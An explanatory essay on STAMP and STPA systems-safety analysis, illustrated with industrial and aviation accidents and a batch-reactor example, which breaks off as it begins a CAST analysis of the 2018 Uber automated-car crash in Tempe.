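# Safety as a Control Problem in Systems That Include AI

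## Why safety can be treated as a control problem

System safety engineers try to keep large technical systems, such as aircraft, chemical plants and railways, from killing people or doing other serious damage. For most of the field's history, they have explained accidents by looking for the part that broke or the person who made a mistake. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that accidents happen because nobody enforced a limit the system had to stay within. She called the model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She built it on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer who spent decades studying industrial risk at the Risø National Laboratory.

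"Control" here means keeping a dangerous process within limits. Dials and computers can do this, and so can guard rails, work procedures, maintenance budgets and laws. When a system includes an AI model, the model is one more part that may act on other parts, and something else has to keep it within limits.

### Accidents as chains of failures

On the older view, an accident is a chain of events, each causing the next and ending in damage. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) gives the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture reaches the metal, which corrodes and weakens until the tank bursts and fragments fly out. An engineer taking this view prevents the accident by breaking the chain with a coating against moisture, thicker metal, a diaphragm that gives way before the tank does, or a mesh screen around the tank. This approach works well for purely physical cases like this one.

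An investigator can always trace a chain of events back one more step, so the "root cause" is wherever the investigator stopped. According to Leveson, people may stop at an event because it is of a familiar kind, it is the first one they feel able to fix, they lack information about what came before it, or it is a politically comfortable answer. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor gave way, along with the control cables that ran through it, but the pilot landed the plane. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974, the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

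Even with the events agreed, the links between them are open to dispute. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to fly the approach named after a radio beacon called Rozo. One of them then typed R into the flight management system, the computer that helps the crew navigate. In that computer R stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains and crashed. Nobody contests either event. Leveson counts seven explanations of how the first led to the second:

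- The pilot changed course without checking what that did to the flight path.
- The captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The approach chart labelled the beacon R, while the computer needed the full name, ROZO.
- The computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one with that identifier.
- American Airlines had not warned crews flying into South America about duplicate identifiers, or trained them properly on the computer's logic.
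- Jeppesen-Sanderson, which supplied both charts and navigation databases, had not told airlines how the two differed.
- No single worldwide standard bound the suppliers of such databases.

Any one of these could logically complete the explanation, and each suggests a different repair, from disciplining a pilot to writing an international standard. Leveson concludes that the choice may reveal more about the investigators than about the crash, and that preventing another crash requires all seven. Investigators who use an event chain can still list all seven, and the official Cali report did cite a display problem, the absence of waypoints behind the aircraft, as a contributing factor. But the event chain gives them no reason to keep looking once they find one link that satisfies them.

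Bhopal shows a different weakness: a chain usually covers the last few hours, and the trouble there had been building for years. In December 1984 water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical that produces great heat on contact with water, at a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city. The escaping gas killed 2,000 people on the older, conservative estimate that Leveson gives, and injured some 200,000. The Indian government blamed the cleaning of a pipe. A worker had washed it out, and nobody had inserted the metal disk that was supposed to back up the leaky valves. (Union Carbide's lawyers argued for sabotage. That matters a great deal for liability, and hardly at all for what follows.)

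The operating manual required refrigeration whenever the chemical was in the system, to keep it at or below 5 °C, with an alarm at 11 °C. The plant's management turned the refrigeration off to save money. The chemical then usually sat at nearly 20 °C, so management raised the alarm threshold to 20 °C, and the plant stopped logging tank temperatures. Demand for the product had dropped sharply after 1981, and Union Carbide pressed its Indian managers to reduce losses without telling them how. They cut the operating and maintenance staff in half. The plant also eliminated the job of second-shift supervisor, who should have overseen the pipe washing. Two years before the disaster, a company audit had reported leaking valves and filter cleaning without the safety disks, but nobody made the changes it recommended. On the night of the disaster, the gas left the vent stack 108 feet up, but the water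 curtain meant to knock it down reached only 40 to 50 feet.

No single decision took the plant from safe to unsafe. Leveson holds that if the disk had been in place, something else would have set off an accident. Nobody can test that counterfactual, but a similar leak had occurred the year before without the catastrophic consequences, and a claim of this kind can hardly get more support than that.

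### Reliability and safety

Leveson thinks people look for the broken part because they confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, and an engineer can estimate it for a single valve. Safety is the absence of losses. Leveson argues that calling a valve "safe" means nothing until you say what plant it is in, because its safety depends on what flows through it, what is downstream, and who opens it and when. Systems theorists call such a property emergent, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and comes from the way the parts interact.

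A system can consist of reliable parts and still be unsafe. The landing legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander generated spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected. The software treated these signals as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface. Charles Perrow coined the term "system accident" for losses like this one, which arise from interactions among parts even if each part meets its specification. Leveson would place the fault in the specification, and testing the software against that specification could not have found it.

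Unreliable behavior can also keep a system safe. An operator who ignores a written procedure is, strictly speaking, unreliable, but sometimes prevents a disaster because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. Operators contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident by following their training. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it bursts, the pressure is higher and the damage worse. Leveson writes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

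### The parts of a control loop

If safety is a property of the whole system, the next question is what keeps that system within its limits. STAMP has a few terms for describing this, which a storage tank can illustrate. Suppose a pump fills an open tank with a corrosive liquid, while an operator watches a level gauge and can shut the inlet valve.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as a burned worker or a poisoned stream. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Liquid running over the rim is a hazard even when nobody is standing underneath. A *safety constraint* is a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to prevent a hazard. In this case, the liquid level must stay below the rim.

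The operator is a *controller*, which in STAMP means any person, organisation or machine that acts to keep something else within its limits. The tank, with its pump and valve, is the *controlled process*. *Feedback* is the information about the process that reaches the controller, here the gauge reading. The operator's *process model* is their belief about how full the tank is, how fast it is filling and whether the valve is open. A machine's process model consists of stored values. A thermostat's may have only one or two variables, whereas controlling air traffic requires a very large model.

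Leveson, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, writes that any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out its actual state. A person who supervises an automated controller also needs a model of how the automation behaves, and the Cali pilots' model of it was wrong. Operators now spend more time monitoring automation and less time working the valves themselves. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson expects the introduction of AI into process control to make the resulting problems worse.

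The operator is also a controlled process. A manager sets the operator's procedures and reads the operator's reports, and the manager has a superior in turn. Together, these loops form a *control structure*, a hierarchy of controllers in which actions pass down and feedback passes up.

### From the legislature to the operator

Leveson draws the hierarchy for the United States. At the top, Congress passes safety laws and funds the agencies that apply them. It learns how well they work from government reports, hearings, lobbyists and accidents. Below Congress are the regulatory agencies, industry associations, insurers, unions and courts. They turn law into regulations, standards, certificates and the threat of lawsuits, and they learn the results from incident reports, audits and whistleblowers. Company management turns these into a safety policy and, more importantly, an allocation of money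 and staff. Operations managers write the procedures and receive problem reports. At the bottom, the operator controls equipment such as valves, directly or through an automated controller, and reads the gauges.

Each level leaves some of the detail to the level below. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives the example of the "general duty" clause in American workplace law, which obliges an employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, but lets the employer choose how. Regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, and technology changed in the meantime. Leaving the method to employers makes feedback more important, because the legislature has to find out whether their methods work.

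A second hierarchy, for design and manufacture, runs alongside this one, and the two have to exchange information. Manufacturers of implanted pacemakers originally assumed that the patients would be adults, lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant the devices in children, and the original hazard analysis stopped applying without anyone having to break a rule.

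### How a loop fails

The pacemaker illustrates the most basic flaw, which is a missing or wrong constraint. Nobody may have identified the hazard, or conditions may have changed after somebody did. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but reused the Ariane 4's inertial reference software, and the rocket was lost on its first flight.

In other cases the constraint is right but the action never takes effect, for example because a valve sticks or a message gets lost. Leveson notes that safety specialists on engineering projects commonly work out the necessary limits but don't communicate them to the designers and testers. Shared responsibility makes such failures more likely. At one iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other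 to repair it.

Feedback can be absent, late or false, and Rasmussen writes that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Leveson describes major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and their instruments wrongly indicated that it had. The designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved.

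Last, the process model can be out of date, or wrong from the start. Leveson considers the most frequent source of system accidents to be a mismatch between a controller's process model and the real state of the process. In one real case she cites, an aircraft's software raised the landing gear while the aircraft was on the ground, because the software had no correct record of that fact. These categories overlap, since bad feedback often causes a wrong process model. The overlap makes the taxonomy untidy but does little harm if the categories serve as a list of places to look.

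### Delay and margin

A control loop can fail because it responds too late, even when the gauge, the operator and the valve all meet their specifications. Suppose, using invented figures, that the storage tank has 10 cm of spare height when the liquid passes its normal mark, and the level rises 2 cm a minute. The tank will start to overflow in 5 minutes unless the flow stops. The gauge sends a reading every 2 minutes, the written procedure allows the operator 3 minutes to confirm the reading and decide, and the valve needs 1 minute to stop the flow. In the worst case, the flow stops after 6 minutes, 1 minute after the tank starts to overflow.

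The general condition is

*D* < *M* / *r*

where *D* is the total delay from the start of the trouble until the correction takes effect, *M* is the margin and *r* is the rate at which the process uses it up. This is plain arithmetic and no special result of STAMP, although Leveson does discuss the delays that go into *D*: sensors that sample only at intervals, actuators that respond slowly, processes that take time to react.

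A valve ten times as reliable would change nothing here. A gauge that reported every 30 seconds would cut the delay to 4.5 minutes and leave 1 cm to spare. Slowing the pump to 1.5 cm a minute would also leave 1 cm. The simple form of the condition assumes a steady rate. In a runaway chemical reaction the rate grows, so the starting value of *r* is too low, and the total rise over the whole delay has to stay below *M*. If the gauge sticks, *D* becomes however long it takes someone to go and check the level.

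The same reasoning applies at higher levels of the hierarchy. Nobody can calculate the margin of a regulatory system in this way, but one can at least compare the speed of rule-making with the speed of change in what the rules are supposed to govern. Rasmussen observed that technology was changing faster than management structures, and that legislation lagged further still. Leveson's usual remedy is to delegate control to a lower level, where information is more up to date.

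### Drift toward the boundary

The margin in the example stays at 10 cm, but in a working organisation it tends to shrink, as it did at Bhopal. Rasmussen explained why ordinary, competent people let this happen.

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than people will put up with if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an accident. Inside the space, people keep trying small variations in how they work, which he compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But management pushes for efficiency, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and people prefer less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move work toward the boundary where accidents happen. A safety campaign pushes the other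 way, but only while somebody keeps it up.

Rasmussen uses defence in depth, the practice of protecting a system with several independent layers, to explain why nobody notices when work moves closer to the edge of safe operation. If one layer fails, nothing visible happens because the others still hold. How close any one person is to the edge therefore depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers, which that person usually cannot see.

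His main illustration is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. In Leveson's retelling, the assistant boatswain, who was supposed to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had gone up to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light for them. The berth did not suit ships of this type, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow to the ramp. The car deck had no dividers, which made loading easy but let the water run to one side as the ship turned. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident.

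Rasmussen was sceptical of trying to prevent accidents simply by adding margin, because people adapt to it and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it, since working close to a boundary they can see may be safer than relying on a wide margin that erodes unnoticed.

The evidence for drift is weaker than the argument's popularity suggests. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, but such reports exist only because a disaster happened, so they leave out companies that reduced their safety margins for twenty years without one. The argument therefore describes a believable mechanism but doesn't show how likely drift is to end in disaster. Rasmussen also warned that after an accident it is always easy to find someone who broke a rule, because everybody bends the rules so often. An investigator looking for drift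 could probably find it just as easily.

### What the model leaves open

In her 2026 restatement, Leveson says that she is extending the old assumptions about accidents, and that engineers still have to control component failures. For example, "this valve must not fail shut" is a good constraint. It belongs alongside constraints on design, management and operations that a list of failures would leave out.

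Leveson does, however, change what "risk" means. Engineers usually define it by the probability of failures and the severity of the result. In STAMP, risk depends on the power of the controls to enforce the constraints. A probability lets engineers compare two designs or show a regulator that a plant falls below some threshold. That use is lost in STAMP because the power of the controls has no units. Rasmussen, by contrast, held that the design of systems like nuclear plants, where accidents are too rare to learn from, must rest on predictive models that include probabilities, and he wanted engineers to develop those models into a tool for daily operation. Leveson had called trying to extend such methods to software and management a dead end. She seems to have the better case for software, because a mistaken requirement produces the same wrong behaviour whenever the same conditions arise,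 so there is no random wear from which to estimate a failure rate. Her case is weaker for pumps and pipes, and an engineer using STAMP can still calculate their failure probabilities.

Safety can be treated as a control problem without assuming that a company obeys equations. Leveson borrowed the loop from control engineering, but a control structure is essentially a diagram of who is responsible for what, what they can do about it, and what information they receive. Her group added a simulation technique to its study of the E. coli contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada, to model how the controls decayed, but the diagram does not depend on simulation. Rasmussen's pressures and boundaries are also an analogy, and he insisted that control has to be studied in a particular system, or type of system, rather than in general.

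STAMP also does not identify whom a court should punish, and Leveson concedes that it will probably be of little use in lawsuits. After two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, the investigation identified 130 factors. One air traffic control operator was court-martialed and acquitted. The obvious worry is that if everybody contributed to an accident, nobody will be held responsible. Part of Leveson's reply, in the 2026 article, is to give each controller a stated responsibility, the authority to carry it out, and a channel through which others can hold that controller to account.

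Engineers apply the model through two methods. They use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to search a control structure for ways a hazard could arise, before any accident has happened. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) provides working instructions for this method. They use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) after an accident to find out why the controls in place did not prevent it.

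## A chemical reactor accident in which every part worked

In 1982 Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who wrote about accidents in process plants, described one at a batch reactor in England, a vessel that makes a chemical one load at a time. A catalyst started a reaction that gave off heat. Vapour carried the heat up to a reflux condenser, where cooling water turned the vapour back into liquid. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of water through the condenser.

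The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. As Leveson retells it, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only started to increase the cooling water, when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

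The rule makes sense for a plant that runs steadily, because freezing the controls keeps the plant steady while someone looks for the fault. But a batch reactor changes from one state to another during every batch, and freezing the controls partway through a change can leave it in a state nobody would have chosen.

The valves, the condenser and the software all did what their specifications required. Leveson writes that no component failed, which is slightly too strong, since a low-oil signal suggests either a gearbox short of oil or a bad sensor. But the gearbox did nothing to heat the reactor, and any other fault signal at that moment would have had the same effect. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) write in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* that the plant lacked a safety constraint on the software.

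STPA is a procedure for finding missing constraints of this kind before a plant runs. Leveson and Thomas (2018) teach its four steps using the automatic brakes of an airliner as an example. The same steps apply to the reactor, given a few assumptions about equipment that Leveson does not describe.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The people with a stake in the plant first say which losses they want to prevent. For the reactor, these would include death or injury, pollution, and lost production.

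The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. A hazard describes the state of the whole system, so "the water valve sticks" does not qualify; it is one possible cause of a hazard. The state also has to be something the designers can influence. Wind may decide whether a gas cloud drifts over a town, but engineers can only control the release. And it has to be a state that the plant never needs to be in, which rules out "catalyst in the reactor". Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards, and they warn against using the word "unsafe" in any of them, because the definition would then be circular. Two are enough here:

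- **H-1:** The reactor produces heat faster than the plant removes it.
- **H-2:** The plant releases the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

Negating a hazard gives a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the plant must remove heat at least as fast as the reactor produces it. In terms of the two flows that the computer controls, water must flow at or above a minimum rate whenever catalyst is present. The minimum rate is necessary because some water was still flowing when the reactor overheated.

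A constraint can also cover what must happen once a hazard has occurred. If the reactor does overheat, the plant must detect it and keep the contents away from people. Neither constraint specifies a device, since choosing one this early could rule out a better one.

### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, with plant engineers and managers at the top, then operators, then the computer, and the reactor with its valves at the bottom. For each controller, the analyst starts from its responsibility and works out what feedback it needs to carry that out.

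| Controller | Responsibility | What it needs to know | Feedback that could supply this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Keep enough water flowing for the catalyst present | Whether catalyst is in the reactor; how much water is flowing | Flow meters on both lines; reactor temperature |
| Operators | Notice when the computer is not keeping the reactor cool, and take over | How hot the reactor is; whether the computer is still adjusting the valves | Temperature display; a message that the controls are frozen |
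| Engineers and managers | Decide how the computer and the operators respond to faults | What each response does at every stage of a batch | Tests of the fault responses; incident reports |

The drawing of the control structure shows functions rather than pipes and cables. It connects the gearbox to the cooling water because the low-oil signal goes into the same computer that sets the water valve. A piping diagram would have no line between the two.

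Leveson and Thomas point out that some flaws are obvious from the drawing alone, such as feedback that goes to a controller that cannot act on it. The gearbox signal, for example, went to a computer that could not add oil to the gearbox. When the computer received the signal, it stopped adjusting two valves that had nothing to do with oil.

An arrow in the drawing means only that a command or report can travel that way. The command may still not be followed, and the report may be false. The last two steps deal with those possibilities.

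### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Opening the catalyst valve, for example, is dangerous when the water is low and harmless when the water is fully on. STPA recognises four types: the controller doesn't give the action; it gives the action when it shouldn't; it gives the action too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or carries on too long. For the reactor, the analyst might write:

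| Type | Cooling water | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not increase the water after catalyst has gone in. | No heat hazard: the batch waits, provided the ingredients are stable. |
| Given | The computer sets a flow too low for the amount of catalyst in the reactor. | The computer adds catalyst while the water is off, or more catalyst than the condenser can cope with. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer increases the water only after the reaction has outrun the condenser. | The computer adds catalyst before the water has reached its required rate. |
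| Stopped too soon or held too long | The computer stops increasing the water before it reaches the required rate, or cuts it off during the reaction. | The computer keeps adding catalyst past the intended dose. |

The accident fits under "stopped too soon" for the water, and arguably under "too early" for the catalyst. The choice of cell doesn't matter much, as long as the accident is somewhere in the table.

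None of the entries mentions a gearbox. At this stage, the analyst can see that too little water is dangerous without knowing what might cause the shortage. The entries also cover only the real state of the plant. In the next step, the analyst considers what the computer has on record.

Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may be inadequate in the worst case. In this plant, the relief valve was the safeguard against overheating. It opened as designed, and the reactor's contents escaped through it.

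Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This claim covers the ways an action can go wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts. An analyst who never considered the first few minutes after the catalyst goes in would miss the most important entry.

Each entry, when negated, becomes a constraint on the controller. For example, if catalyst is in the reactor, the computer must not stop increasing the water flow before it reaches the required rate. The freeze rule contradicts this constraint, and anyone who compared the two could see it.

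### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst asks why a controller would give an unsafe control action, and why a correct action might not take effect. For the first question, Leveson and Thomas consider a broken controller, a flaw in the rules it uses to choose actions, a bad instruction from another controller, and a wrong process model. In their airliner example, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controller's process model then shows the aircraft as already stopped, so the controller doesn't brake.

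A list for the reactor might begin with these loss scenarios:

1. **The freeze rule.** Catalyst has gone in and the computer has begun to increase the water. A fault signal arrives from somewhere in the plant. The computer holds every control where it is, and the water stays too low.
2. **A false record of the flow.** The computer commands the water valve to open and records the water as flowing. No meter checks this, and the supply pipe is blocked.
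3. **Attention in the wrong place.** The alarm is about a gearbox, so the operators go to the gearbox, and nobody watches the reactor temperature.
4. **A stuck valve.** The computer gives the right command and the valve doesn't move.

The stuck valve is an ordinary component failure, which STPA also covers. The third scenario is conjecture because Leveson does not say what the operators did that day, but operators in other accidents have lacked the reading they needed. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, liquid rose past the permitted level in a tower that had no sensors above that level. The rise took several hours, according to Leveson and Stephanopoulos, and nobody noticed until it was too late.

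The analyst can also ask where the freeze rule came from. Someone told the programmers what to do about "a fault" without distinguishing between kinds of fault or stages of a batch. Leveson and Stephanopoulos's checklist of control flaws includes time lags nobody accounted for and changes to a process without matching changes to its control rules. A rule copied from a continuously running plant would have both flaws.

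The freeze rule is easy to find if you know how the accident ended. Controlled trials are needed to test whether analysts do as well without that knowledge.

### The design requirements

Each scenario leads to one or more requirements:

- The computer must confirm from a flow meter that the water has reached its required rate before it opens the catalyst valve.
- If a fault signal arrives while catalyst is in the reactor, the computer must stop adding catalyst and keep the water at the required rate.
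- A fault in equipment that doesn't affect cooling must alert the operators and leave the valves under normal control.
- The operators must have a temperature alarm that works independently of the computer, and a way to open the water valve by hand.
- The relief valve must discharge into a vessel large enough to hold the reactor's contents.
- Before engineers change a fault rule, they must check what it does at every stage of a batch.

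The first requirement is the most effective because it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the fault. If the water is already flowing at its full rate when the catalyst goes in, freezing the controls keeps it flowing at that rate. With this requirement, each batch uses some extra water and takes a few minutes longer.

The second needs more thought than it seems to, because some reactions stall if the mixture gets too cold. Unreacted material then builds up and can react all at once later, so a chemist would have to work out the right flow for each stage. Replacing the freeze rule with "open the water fully on any fault" would be risky for the same reason.

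None of these requirements asks for a more reliable valve.

### A fault tree of the same plant

Most engineers would have analysed this plant with a fault tree. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works backward through the events that could cause it, joining them with gates. An OR gate means any one of the events is enough, and their probabilities roughly add if the events are rare. An AND gate means all of them must happen, and their probabilities multiply if the events are independent.

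Failures of redundant parts often aren't independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, mention a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because the mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

Suppose that the reactor overheats if the water valve sticks nearly shut, or the main water pump stops and its standby doesn't start, or the computer stops working. The figures here are invented. Out of a million batches, the valve sticks in 20 and the computer stops working in 10. The main pump stops in 1,000, and the standby fails to start 1 time in 100, so both pumps fail in 10 batches.

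The freeze rule is not in this tree. Suppose also that the water takes ten minutes to reach its full rate after the catalyst goes in, and that a fault signal arrives from somewhere in the plant once every 1,000 hours on average. The probability that one arrives during those ten minutes is

(1/6 hour) / (1,000 hours) ≈ 0.000167

or about 167 batches in a million. Now let the owner replace every part in the tree with one that fails a tenth as often:

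| Cause of overheating (invented figures, per million batches) | Original parts | Parts ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| Water valve sticks | 20 | 2 |
| Both pumps fail | 10 | 0.1 |
| Computer stops working | 10 | 1 |
| **Total in the fault tree** | **40** | **3.1** |
| Freeze while the water is still low | 167 | 167 |
| **Total including the freeze** | **207** | **170** |

According to the fault tree, the plant is now about thirteen times safer. The real risk has fallen by 18 percent. (The calculation counts every freeze in the ten minutes as an accident, which is too pessimistic, since a freeze in the ninth minute would leave the water almost fully on. Halving the figure would not change the argument.)

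A more reliable gearbox would help a little by sending fewer low-oil signals. But the freeze rule applied to any fault in the plant, so each new safety sensor would add another signal that could make the computer freeze the controls.

An analyst who knew about the rule could include this path in a fault tree by drawing "fault signal arrives" and "water still low" under an AND gate, just as in the calculation. But an analyst who builds the tree by asking what might break has no reason to think of it. Leveson complains that many fault trees have a box labelled "Software Fails", and calls such boxes useless and misleading. In this accident the software carried out its instructions exactly, so the owner would have learned nothing about the danger even from a correct probability in that box.

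### Mars Polar Lander

The loss of Mars Polar Lander followed the same pattern. Its software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface because of signals from its unfolding legs. The software requirements did not mention those signals, and Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed to be running at that point in the descent. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor.

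Shutting down the engines when the legs signal contact is right at touchdown but fatal in the air, much as freezing the controls is right only when the plant is steady. An STPA table would have listed shutting down the engines too early, and in step 4 the analysts would have asked what could make the software do that. People on the project already knew about the false signals.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

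After both accidents, engineers could say which rule they should have changed. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems there would always be another accident. He developed this argument after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He used "system accident" to mean failures that combine in ways nobody anticipated. Leveson also uses the term for accidents in which nothing fails.

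The argument depends on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't understand in time. Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked rental cars, and ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove them. A system is tightly coupled if a change in one part spreads to others too quickly for anyone to step in.

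Perrow held that accidents are "normal" in a system with both properties, meaning that they will happen sooner or later whatever people do. Adding safety devices makes the system more complex and may cause new accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

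His description fits the batch reactor well. Nobody expected gearbox oil to affect cooling, and once the catalyst was in, there was little time to discover the connection. But the designers had created that connection with a single rule in a specification, and they could have removed it. In an older plant with a separate controller for each valve, the low-oil signal could not have affected the water.

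Leveson, Dulac and colleagues also make this their main reply to Perrow in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argue that engineers choose how tightly to couple a design, so Perrow was wrong to assign whole industries to one category. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and airliners crash very rarely. He placed mining relatively low on his chart, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. The record of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the political scientist Scott Sagan collected many near misses, and Leveson and colleagues admit that his cases could show either good defences or good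 luck.

Their other reply is that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts that don't need to interact, or install an interlock. They don't need to predict every accident, either. Dulac and colleagues note that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having listed every way it might sink. The reactor's equivalent is the vessel that catches the discharge, whatever caused the overheating. Perrow could answer that the vessel is one more safety device, like the piece of zirconium. He would find it harder to object to the requirement to start the water first, since it removes an interaction.

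Even so, Perrow's claim was about future accidents. The reactor had two flows and one bad rule, and showing that someone could have fixed that rule doesn't show that a large plant has no others like it. Leveson and Stephanopoulos describe a modern plant in which software can adjust hundreds of valves at once to regulate hundreds of measurements. They call the underlying problem the "curse of flexibility", meaning that software removes the limit physical materials place on how complicated a machine can get. Engineers can use STPA to search such a plant for problems, but they can't use it to prove that they have found them all. Perrow seems to me too pessimistic about whether any particular accident can be prevented, but his claim is harder to refute when applied to all accidents together.

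### The high-reliability school

A more optimistic group of researchers, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system. They attributed the good record to the organisations' habits of making safety a priority, paying attention to small problems, duplicating equipment and checks, and letting front-line staff act on their own judgement. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

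A second computer with the same specification would not have saved the reactor, because it would have frozen the controls at the same moment. Duplicated software can also add problems. Leveson reports that when NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the two versions.

Front-line authority looks more promising. An operator who shut off the catalyst and opened the water by hand could probably have stopped the overheating. Leveson and colleagues observe that the sailor's authority works because it allows only changes toward a state that is almost always safe. At a busy airport, by contrast, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The reactor operator's position is closer to the sailor's, as long as the operator knows that the reactor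 is getting hot. An alarm about gearbox oil does not indicate overheating, so the operator's freedom to act is of little use without the temperature alarm from the list of requirements.

Leveson and colleagues also doubt the evidence. The researchers picked organisations with good records, so they cannot show that the habits they saw there produced those records. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. The people in these organisations understand their technology almost completely, and safety is a large part of each organisation's purpose. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate, which is hard to reconcile with their own claim that carriers are safe because they are loosely coupled.

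SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that protects submarines against flooding, is the only organisation that Leveson and colleagues credit with really putting safety first. In the programme's first 45 years, the Navy did not lose a submarine through a lack of hull integrity. SUBSAFE enforces a few narrow constraints, and the Navy has no competitors to undercut it. The reactor's cooling constraint is just as narrow, but the owner of a chemical plant has to sell the product. If a rule holds back the catalyst for a few minutes in every batch, somebody will eventually want to shorten that delay.

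## The automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV being driven by software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Like many newer controllers, the software worked out the state of the world from camera images and laser echoes. Engineers had trained it on examples, so nobody could look up the rule it used to tell a bicycle from a car, whereas anyone could have read the rule for the chemical reactor's computer in its specification.

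The ride-hailing company Uber was testing the car, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report contains most of what an investigator needs to apply CAST, the STAMP method for explaining accidents.

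CAST has five steps. The investigator assembles the facts, draws the control structure, examines each controller, looks for flaws that span the whole structure, and writes recommendations. CAST and STPA use the same kind of diagram, so an investigator can start from an existing STPA, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out.

### Step 1: the facts

The investigator first names the loss, the hazard and the constraint, as in STPA. The loss is the death of a person on the road. The hazard is that the car is heading for someone with too little distance left to avoid them, and the constraint is that the car must slow down or steer away while it still can. The investigator then writes down what happened, leaving out phrases such as "failed to" and "should have" because they already imply a conclusion.

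The car was in the right-hand lane of a street with a 45 mph limit. It carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label the software gave Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
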